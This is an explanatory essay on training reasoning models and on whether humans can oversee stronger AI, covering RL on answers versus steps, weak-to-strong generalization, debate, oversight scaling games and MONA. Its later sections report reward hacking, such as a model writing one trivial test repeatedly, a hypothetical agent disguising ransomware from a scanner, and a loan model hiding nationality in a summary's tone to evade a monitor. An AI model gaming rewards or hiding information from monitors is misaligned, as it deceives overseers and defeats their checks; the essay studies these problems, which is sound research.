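Models usually learn to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero, hypothesizing that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". People tend to leave their doubts and checks out of written solutions, so a model that imitates those solutions may not learn to check its own work.

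R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. For the second model, R1, the team therefore first trained the model to imitate thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-like style, and then rewarded it for its answers. They finished the model with another round of imitation and another of reinforcement learning. The scores at these stages provide a rough test of the hypothesis.

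| Test | R1-Zero | Human-style start, then reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME 2024** | 77.9% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| **Chinese school mathematics olympiad** | 88.1% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| **Graduate-level science questions** | 75.8% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| **Programming problems (LiveCodeBench)** | 50.0% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| **Following instructions** | 46.6% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

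The first three rows fit the hypothesis, at least in the middle column, but the programming scores go against it. The stages differed in more than the human-style examples, so the table can't show whether the hypothesis is right. To find out, DeepSeek would have had to train two models for the same length of time with the same rewards, one with the examples and one without.

One of those other differences is a small process reward. To stop R1 from mixing languages, the team rewarded it for the proportion of words in its reasoning that were in the right language. They tested the effect separately and found a slight loss of performance, as the arithmetic predicts when a bonus favors a way of reasoning that people like. They accepted the loss because people preferred the result, and readability was part of what they wanted.

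R1-Zero also depended far more on human work than AlphaGo Zero did. Its starting model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which included much mathematics and programming, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek removed human examples from only one stage of training. Guo and colleagues suggest that the earlier training enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

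### Does training on answers add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only picks among solutions that a model could already write, removing human judgement from the reward is not enough to produce discoveries. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning is limited in this way. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries.

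An invented example with two problems shows why the number of tries matters.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of solving problem A in one try** | 10% | 90% |
| **Chance of solving problem B in one try** | 2% | 0% |
| **Average score with one try** | 6% | 45% |
| **Average score with 256 tries** | 99.7% | 50% |

Training makes this model much more useful to someone who asks once. But the model can no longer solve problem B, and it can't solve any problem that it couldn't solve before.

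Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Their mathematics experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With one try, the trained models did better, in one case by nearly 30%, but the untrained models overtook them as the number of tries grew. With 128 tries at each problem in the Minerva set, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before training than after. The untrained models also gave reasonably high probabilities to the solutions that the trained ones wrote, so those solutions were not new to them. Six different learning algorithms gave similar results.

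With enough tries, a model might guess the right answer. The team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of its 25, so guessing explains little of the result there. In programming, passing a full set of tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

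Training a model on solutions from a stronger model extended the range of problems it could solve. In Go, by contrast, the model trained by imitation fell behind AlphaGo Zero. The difference is probably due to AlphaGo Zero's search, which DeepSeek's method lacks. The teacher also matters, because a stronger model can provide solutions that the student would almost never find on its own.

Several researchers have disputed the finding. Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that pass@$k$ gives too much credit to right answers with bad reasoning. When they counted a right answer only if another model judged its reasoning valid, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME problems, even with many tries. This is hard to reconcile with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, though those covered only a few dozen mostly easier problems.

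In 2025, a group at Nvidia instead trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and programming. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. On several mathematics tests, however, the range of problems it could solve stayed the same or shrank, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that training on problems in a planned order produces gains beyond the base model.

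The dispute is partly about what it means for a model to be "able" to solve a problem. Even a program that typed random letters would eventually write a correct proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that their untrained models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 tries, which is a practical number. Still, a model that finds a proof once in 1,000 tries is of little use if nobody can check which attempt is correct. On present evidence, short training that rewards correct answers mostly makes rare successes common, while longer training on well-chosen problems can sometimes enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

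### Step rewards in small models

A model that rarely succeeds has the most to gain from rewards for steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) tested this on GSM8K problems with a very small model of 0.5 billion parameters. Its process reward was the proportion of the model's steps whose calculation matched one in the human reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. The paper mixed this reward in different proportions with a reward for the right answer.

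| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 63.7% |
| **0.9** | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| **0.5** | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| **0.1** | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| **0** | 1 | 53.8% |

Rewarding only steps beat rewarding only answers by 10 percentage points on 1,319 test problems, too large a gap to be explained by luck in the choice of problems. This process reward favoured human-recognised strategies more than Lightman's labels did, because a correct solution by another route could lose marks if its intermediate numbers didn't match those in the written solution. It still helped, as one would expect while a model is far weaker than the people who wrote the solutions. The last matching calculation usually gives the answer, so the process reward also partly rewarded correct answers.

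According to the paper's abstract, the step reward also made the reasoning more valid, but the paper's own measurements contradict this. On 45 selected questions, 22% of the solutions from the step-trained model were logically well formed, compared with 40% from the answer-trained model and 56% from the model before training. Rewarding separate calculations had taught the model to produce calculations, but not necessarily to connect them into an argument. Its solutions were long and repeated themselves or contradicted earlier lines. Adding a little reward for answers (the 0.9 and 0.1 mixture) raised the share of well-formed solutions to 60%.

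In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used step scores only where the answers gave no information. They trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters using DeepSeek's method. Before training, the larger model failed every attempt at 41.7% of MATH problems and 79.2% of problems in a harder set. A process reward model scored the steps when every attempt at a problem failed, but only the answers counted when some attempts succeeded and others failed.

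For each step, the method adds up the scores of that step and all later ones, so an early step earns credit for what it leads to. It then compares the total with the average for the same problem. A style of writing that raises every score equally therefore gains the model nothing, which blocks one kind of reward hacking. The model could still benefit from a trick that raises some scores more than others.

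Agrawal and colleagues report that this improved average accuracy on six tests by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. When they instead rewarded models for the combined step scores alone, the scores rose but the number of correct answers stayed flat. The step judge was also less reliable on harder problems, where it gave low scores to many correct solutions. Using the judge only when every attempt has failed avoids penalising those solutions, but it means relying on the judge for the problems where it is least reliable.

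*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a theoretical case for step rewards. It assumes that a model can get every training answer right by a shortcut, such as spotting a phrase that tends to go with a certain answer, and that the shortcut is easier to learn than the real reasoning. Rewarding answers then favours the shortcut, even with more problems of the same kind. Rewarding steps rules out the shortcut if it can't produce convincing steps. But hard problems rarely have a shortcut that always works, and the repetitive solutions from the 0.5-billion-parameter model show that a model can earn step rewards without reasoning well.

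### Learning to check steps from answers alone

In 2022, Uesato's reward model incidentally learned to check steps without step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) developed a method to produce this effect deliberately. They train a model to judge solutions rather than write them. The judge reads a finished solution, reasons about it, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then says whether the whole solution is right. It is rewarded only if this final verdict is correct. A judge that finds the real error is more likely to give the right verdict, so training should strengthen careful checking.

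They tested it on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. A model with 4 billion parameters improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on only 3,200 solutions. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* scored 56.5. The two judges started from different models, so the labels don't explain the whole difference. But a model evidently can learn to locate errors from answers alone, at least in mathematics.

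Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z;\mathbf{Y}\mid R) \ \geq\ H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid \mathbf{Y},R)$$

The left side is the information that the written reasoning $Z$ gives about the correctness of the steps, $\mathbf{Y}$, beyond what the judge worked out on first reading, $R$. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the verdict $D$ after that first reading. The second depends on how often the judge is wrong ($P_e$), and the third is the uncertainty that would remain after learning which steps were valid. If the verdict has one bit of uncertainty after the first reading, the judge errs 10% of the time, and the steps fully determine the verdict, then the reasoning must give at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

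This guarantees less than it seems to, because knowing only that a solution contains a mistake somewhere could supply all 0.53 bits of information about its steps. The evidence that the judge finds the right step comes from the test results, not the theorem.

The formula does explain why the method should struggle on tasks such as searching the web. An agent can take a bad step in these tasks and still complete them, so the result is weaker evidence about each step. On such tasks, the same model's accuracy in finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

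These results weaken the case for human step labels in mathematics, but they don't show that answers are enough to train a solver. The judge could still reject a valid step that was too hard for it to check, and training a solver against the judge would discourage such steps.

### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematicians can avoid relying on a fallible judge by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a small example, a proof that if $A$ is true, then $B$ implies $A$.

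1. Assume $A$.
2. Assume $B$.
3. $A$ holds, by the first line.
4. So $B$ implies $A$.

At each line, the program looks up the rule the writer cites and checks that it applies. If the writer tried to conclude $C$ in the third line, the program would reject the step at once. It would accept a strange or ugly step as long as the cited rule applied.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a process reward model, which predicts whether a step is right, from a program that checks the step against a fixed rule. A solver can learn to exploit errors in the model's predictions. Proof checking uses a fixed rule, so it gives feedback on every step without relying on expert judgment.

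A valid step may not help complete a proof, so DeepMind's AlphaProof had to learn which steps were useful from the proofs it completed. Like AlphaZero, it searched ahead using a network that suggested steps and estimated how far the proof was from finished. Every step carried the same penalty, which favoured shorter proofs but no particular method of proof.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the roughly 600 contestants solved. AlphaProof and a second DeepMind program, built for geometry, together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six, and people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof is the closest case in mathematics to AlphaGo Zero, but it began by learning from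 human proofs and used a Lean library of definitions and theorems that people chose.

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 research manuscripts written by a model that it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. Readers of a formalised result need to check only that the Lean statement matches the theorem in the text, while the other results have to be checked line by line. The manuscripts are evidence of what the model can do, but they don't show whether it learned this from rewards for steps or for answers.

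### Where models have overtaken the people who would label them

In contest programming, models surpassed most potential human labellers early. The finished R1 ranked above 96.3% of human participants on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems set at the world finals of the main university programming contest, which no human team managed. Very few people would be qualified to label the steps of such a system, and some of them would be marking solutions to problems they had failed to solve.

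At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language, although a few students scored higher. Most people who could label steps for a model like GPT-4 in 2023 could not have matched that result. In research mathematics, how models compare with experts depends on the field. A specialist may still know more than the model about her own problem, but no single specialist could judge every step in 722 manuscripts from many fields.

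Software can check programming solutions and contest answers, so developers could keep training models after the models overtook their human labellers. Proofs in ordinary language have no such automatic check, so human graders had to decide whether each Olympiad proof worked, including any they would not have thought of themselves.

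## Can people judge the steps of a system that is better than they are?

Judging work is often easier than doing it, so a system trained to produce what its judges prefer may come to surpass them. This is the main reply to Silver and Sutton's claim that human judgment limits a system's performance. For example, the people who graded the 2025 Olympiad proofs did not need to be able to write them. How far a system can surpass its judges depends on the task and on whether the judges all make the same mistakes.

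### When is judging easier than doing?

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people several minutes, but anyone can quickly check that $83 \times 97 = 8051$. Similarly, the reader of a proof only has to follow each line, while the author had to choose it from countless valid lines that lead nowhere.

Suppose a mathematician solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time. When she reads other people's attempts, she accepts 95% of the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. If a program writes proofs no better than hers and submits only those she accepts, the share of correct ones is

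$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.68$$

Her checking raises the share of correct proofs from 10% among all those the program writes to 68% among those she accepts. If she accepted 40% of the wrong proofs, the share would rise to only 21%. The calculation also assumes that the program hasn't learned to write the kinds of wrong proofs she misses.

A chess master might miss a forced checkmate in five moves during a game, but once someone shows it to her, she can check every possible reply, much as she could check a proof. A quiet positional move in chess or Go, one that captures nothing and makes no immediate threat, is much harder to judge. A master has to foresee how both sides would play for perhaps thirty moves, which takes the same skill she uses to choose her own moves.

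Judging work is easier than doing it when the work itself contains the reasons for accepting it, but not when the judge has to predict distant consequences. Many tasks require both kinds of judgment. An overseer can check an investment plan against every risk she knows about, but she may need to understand the market better than the plan's author to notice a risk that nobody has thought of.

### How often does a judge pick the better move?

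Suppose a master compares two moves by estimating how often each would win. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the two errors are independent. The error in the difference between them then has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{2}$, or about 7 points. If the better move's true lead is $\delta$, and the master also underrates that move by a constant amount $b$, she picks it with probability

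$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta - b}{0.05\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls less than $x$ standard deviations above its average. With no bias, she picks the better move 92% of the time when it leads by 10 points, but only 56% of the time when it leads by 1 point.

Now suppose that the better move is unfamiliar and that masters all underrate it by 3 points because they learned from the same teachers and books. A master still picks it 84% of the time if it is 10 points better, but only 39% of the time if it is 1 point better, which is worse than a coin toss. The table shows the effect of averaging several masters' estimates in the 1-point case.

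| Masters averaged | Picks the better move, no shared bias | Picks the better move, shared bias of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 56% | 39% |
| **9** | 66% | 20% |
| **25** | 76% | 8% |
| **100** | 92% | 0.2% |

Averaging judgments removes random errors but leaves the shared bias. Adding judges therefore helps when the better step's true lead is larger than the bias, and does harm when it is smaller. The bias was larger in backgammon, where nearly all experts slotted with an opening 4-1, a play that was worse by less than a hundredth of a point.

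Training on many judgements has the same effect as enlarging the panel, so judges who are right only 56% of the time can teach a program well if they share no bias.

### Chess players who make different mistakes

Independent errors can cancel even when nobody judges anything. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the next character in written records of human chess games, without giving them the rules. The games came from a collection of about a billion. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

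When the networks chose moves with the same frequencies as the people in their data, they played no better than those people. When they nearly always chose the move they considered most likely, the 1000 and 1300 networks both reached a rating of about 1500. The team explains this as a majority vote. A weak player may play sensibly until one blunder, but different players blunder in different ways, so the sensible move remains the most popular. Voting improved the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

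The 1500 network did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players' moves varied less in common positions, and suspect this left fewer errors for a vote to remove. They liken a player rated 1000 to a noisy version of one rated 1500, but say this does not hold for players rated 1500 and 2000.

Voting also doesn't help when most players reject a good idea, such as the novel line that only 10% of experts chose in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could devise.

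In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts whose errors were independent by design. Each expert knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A network trained on their writing still answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The researchers caution that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which a majority vote can't be relied on to correct.

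They also found that a network can learn each subject from the people who understand it, even when the majority is wrong, if people write mostly about what they know best. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing up judgement on the same principle for tasks that no single expert can judge. It uses "complementary labels", which mark a particular answer as wrong without identifying the right one. For example, a heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease.

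Labels that rule out one wrong answer are enough to estimate how accurate a system is. Suppose each question has four possible answers and the experts rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. A system that is wrong 30% of the time will choose the excluded answer on 10% of questions, so tripling that figure gives its error rate. This method makes good use of what different specialists know, but it would not detect a mistake shared by all the heart specialists.

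### Can a weak teacher train a strong student?

In the mathematician's example, the program was no better than its judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when the learner starts out far more capable than its judge. They used a small language model in place of the human overseer.

1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
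2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct answers} - \text{teacher}}$$

In a test with images, for instance, the teacher labelled 56.6% of pictures correctly. A student trained on the teacher's labels got 64.2% right, and the same student trained on correct labels got 74.9%. Training on the teacher's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the lowest and highest scores, or about 42% of the gap.

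| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| **Classifying text** | About half, with GPT-4 as student and a teacher at the level of GPT-2 |
| **Chess puzzles** | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close |
| **Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer** | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

In the chess task, the model had to give the first move of a puzzle's solution. For any given teacher, larger students recovered less of the gap, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a much stronger player. The largest students did considerably better when the weak model taught a slightly stronger one, which then taught the next. The same approach gave small gains on text tasks and none on preferences.

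Of the three tasks, predicting preferences is the closest to supplying a reward, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. It was also the task where students improved least on their teachers. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately the student predicted preferences. They did not train a chatbot on those predictions, so no chatbot had a chance to exploit the errors in them.

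A careful overseer might label only the steps she is sure about. Researchers tested a version of this by training models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models often improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but they did no better than before, or slightly worse, on the hardest ones.

#### Mistakes that a student can copy

Burns and colleagues also compared teachers that were equally accurate but made different kinds of errors. If a teacher's errors were random, the student became much more accurate than the teacher. If the errors followed a pattern that the student could easily reproduce, it learned them too and barely improved on the teacher. In the most extreme test, they added the teacher's answer to every question, and the student recovered about 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% without those answers.

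In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. But Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human writing. A belief that is common in textbooks would then be especially easy for a model to copy.

Later theory supports this distinction. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that the most accurate supervisor need not be the best, because a student may filter out some errors and inherit others. A teacher who is wrong 20% of the time at random can be more useful than one who is wrong 10% of the time in a consistent pattern. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified network and finds that the student can suppress random variation in the teacher's labels but "cannot recover what the teacher could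 not represent". Stopping training early helps in this model because the student learns the correct pattern before it learns the teacher's errors.

Researchers still disagree about why students surpass their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists possible explanations, including greater capacity, differences in training method and early stopping. It also cites large experiments in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually eliminated the gain. An overseer with a consistent blind spot may therefore do more harm by labelling more steps. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes an attempt to learn which labels to trust. It notes that students trained on weak labels have generally performed worse than those trained on correct ones, and that confident errors do much more damage when the student faces unfamiliar examples.

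The results of these experiments also depend on what the student model had already learned. A large language model has been trained on a wide range of text, so a weak teacher may only need to show it which task to perform. A Go program that starts from random play has no such knowledge. If its only feedback is a master's scores, it gets no evidence that a move she underrates wins more often.

### Letting two programs argue

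A designer can also help the judge, which researchers call scalable oversight. The best-known form is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a judge decides which is right.

Debate could, in principle, help a judge who cannot evaluate the quiet Go move. One program claims that the move wins. Its opponent chooses the reply most likely to refute the claim, the first program answers, and they continue to the end of the game. The judge then only has to count the territory. If both sides play perfectly, the first program wins exactly when its claim is true. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the general theorem behind this idea, which Irving and colleagues proved in 2018. With perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount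 of time.

Real debaters are not perfect, and an argument about government policy, unlike a board game, doesn't end with a score to count. To measure whether judges improve, researchers have to use questions whose answers they already know, so even the best experiments only approximate tasks that have no final result.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. By design, about half of them began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, with three short turns each.

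| Help given to human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| **One adviser arguing for an assigned answer** | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| **Debate, one judge** | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| **Debate, weighted vote among several judges** | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate were statistically significant, while the single adviser gave no benefit, even though judges could question it. But a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still a poor source of reward, since guessing would be right half the time. The improvement may also be narrow. Carro and colleagues say it carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

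Debate helped AI judges less consistently. In one set of tests, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges were not significantly more accurate. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Panels of dissimilar judges showed the opposite pattern. Shared bias could explain this, because similar judges probably make more of the same mistakes.

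Carro and colleagues also summarise early attempts to train models through debate. One study found that a weaker AI judge's decisions improved a model's mathematical reasoning, although the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Another found less reward hacking with debate than when an AI judge rated answers without it.

### When does a critic help?

Debates take time, and much of their benefit may come from hearing one good objection. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Programs could check every answer, so the judge's mistakes could be identified. The study scored judges out of 100, giving equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions,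 and compared debate with hearing only the proposer's defence.

| Debaters and judge | Problems debater solves alone | Problems judge solves alone | Gain in judge's score from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B** | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| **Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B** | 65.2% | 52.0% | None |
| **gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B** | 67.7% | 59.0% | None |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash** | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
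| **Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5** | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but a critic made it a much better judge of other solutions. The critic could point to where a proposed rule failed on an example, and the judge could check that place without solving the puzzle. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This helps training more than rejecting fewer correct solutions would, because accepting a wrong solution rewards a mistake, which is worse than withholding a deserved reward.

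Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two critic-judge pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judges summarised its objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

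People can benefit from AI critics too. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which points out errors in code, did better than individual human reviewers. However, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that people working with CriticGPT did not do better than CriticGPT alone. If the overseer adds nothing to the AI's judgement, the reward has the AI's blind spots, even though a person officially supplies it.

An overseer can err by accepting a critic's bad advice or by ignoring its good advice. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that recent work traces the main limit to how designers present the help and which cases they send to people, not to how accurate people are on their own. A reviewer might therefore contribute more by judging only the cases where the AI is unreliable. But designers usually identify those cases by the AI's confidence, so they will miss errors it makes with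 high confidence, as when KataGo rated its ring of stones as safe.

### Breaking a task into smaller ones

Ought's proposal to divide a review of medical evidence into short questions relies on people judging the parts better than the whole. According to *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025), this approach requires that people understand the task well enough to divide it, that the AI can do at least some of the parts, and that people can put the results back together.

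An overseer can still make mistakes when a plan is divided well. If the plan has 20 parts and she judges each one correctly 98% of the time, she judges all of them correctly only about 67% of the time. She can also approve every part of a plan that fails as a whole. In Go, a quiet move often makes several small gains in different areas of the board, none of which would justify it alone. A master who scored each area separately would also have to know how the areas affect one another, and the program may understand that better than she does.

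### What happens as the gap in ability grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails. They had language models of different abilities play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. From the results, they gave every model an Elo rating in each role. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

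$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so an overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. They then fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots, and used these to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points higher in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
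| **Debate** | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| **Mafia** | Find the secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| **Backdoor code** | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| **Wargames** | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate's rate is not directly comparable with the others, though it is much the highest, because a judge who picked one of two sides at random would be right half the time. A better reason for optimism is that, on most of the question sets, more capable models were better judges but hardly more successful debaters. In the code game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger attackers more often produced a flaw that worked.

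The outcome of a debate also depends on which debater argues for the truth. Kim and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo and the stronger GPT-4o, using questions about long texts and graduate-level science.

| Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Correct with GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Correct with GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | GPT-4-Turbo | 67.5% | 74.4% |
| **GPT-4-Turbo** | GPT-4o | 60.3% | 57.4% |

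One debate study concludes that a stronger judge matters more than a stronger debater. But GPT-4o, the stronger judge, did better than the weaker one only when the honest debater was another copy of GPT-4o, and did slightly worse when the dishonest debater was. These results could also be explained by a judge favouring arguments written in its own style.

Engels and colleagues considered whether a chain of overseers could supervise a much stronger system, with each overseer supervising one slightly stronger than itself. The staged training that helped with the chess puzzles used the same idea. Smaller gaps in ability make each stage safer, but every stage has to succeed. If each of five stages succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time, so adding stages eventually does more harm than good. The players in these games were all language models, so the estimates don't show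 how quickly a human overseer would fall behind.

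## What is gained and lost by keeping human approval in training?

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to make money with a computer and rewards it for profit. During training, the agent happens to send out ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. Profit rises, so training makes this behaviour more likely. The company scans outgoing code and catches the ransomware. If the company then penalises the agent for each detection and continues training, the agent could stop sending ransomware, but it would earn more by compressing the code so that the scanner misses it.

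In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use this imaginary case to argue for keeping human approval in training. People can change the reward when they notice a strategy they would never have allowed, but the reward reinforces any such strategy they miss. Better judging would catch more of these strategies, but probably not all once a system is far more capable than its judges. Like Ought, Farquhar and colleagues worry that a capable system could corrupt the measure of its own success.

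The main concern is reward hacking that takes several steps. A chatbot that flatters its user needs only one step. An agent that covers a camera and then does something the camera would have recorded needs two steps, and neither step earns the extra reward alone. Such plans are harder to catch because each step may look harmless, and an early step can make it harder for the overseer to check later ones.

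### How MONA works

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training is short-sighted, but the overseer who gives the approval looks ahead.

1. The program takes a step, $a_t$, in situation $s_t$.
2. It receives a reward for the immediate result, $r^I$, which is often zero until the task is finished.
3. The overseer forecasts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what it leads to. This forecast is the approval, $r^A$.
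4. Training makes the step more or less likely according to the sum of these two numbers and ignores all later rewards.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the step that maximises the expected total from that point on:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\, r(s_k,a_k)\right]$$

MONA maximises only

$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

To do this, programmers can cut each run into one-step runs and then apply a standard learning method.

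A process reward alone does not prevent tampering that takes several steps. If ordinary training adds up the scores for each step, a program can still learn to accept a low score now to earn a higher one later. Under MONA, a step that sets up tampering earns nothing from the tampering that follows. The overseer therefore only has to rate that first step below a normal one, which she may well do just because it looks odd, even if she doesn't recognise the plan.

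### Three test environments

In the first environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct, but its instructions didn't ask whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. Some invented scores show the temptation:

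| First step | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thorough tests** | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| **One trivial test, repeated** | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial test because it leads to a higher total reward. MONA trains the first step only on the reward for the tests themselves, so it favours thorough ones.

The real models behaved the same way. After about 500 training updates, the ordinary model answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, on a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinary model earned more reward in training but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

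MONA succeeded here partly by luck. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, said that the rater probably favored comprehensive tests slightly, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If it had scored trivial and thorough tests equally, MONA would have given the model no incentive to write thorough ones. The method can work with a poor overseer, but only if the overseer's ratings favor the desired behavior.

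In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. In the constructed dataset, the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

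The ordinary model scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It said a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it said she had "very little disposable income". The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

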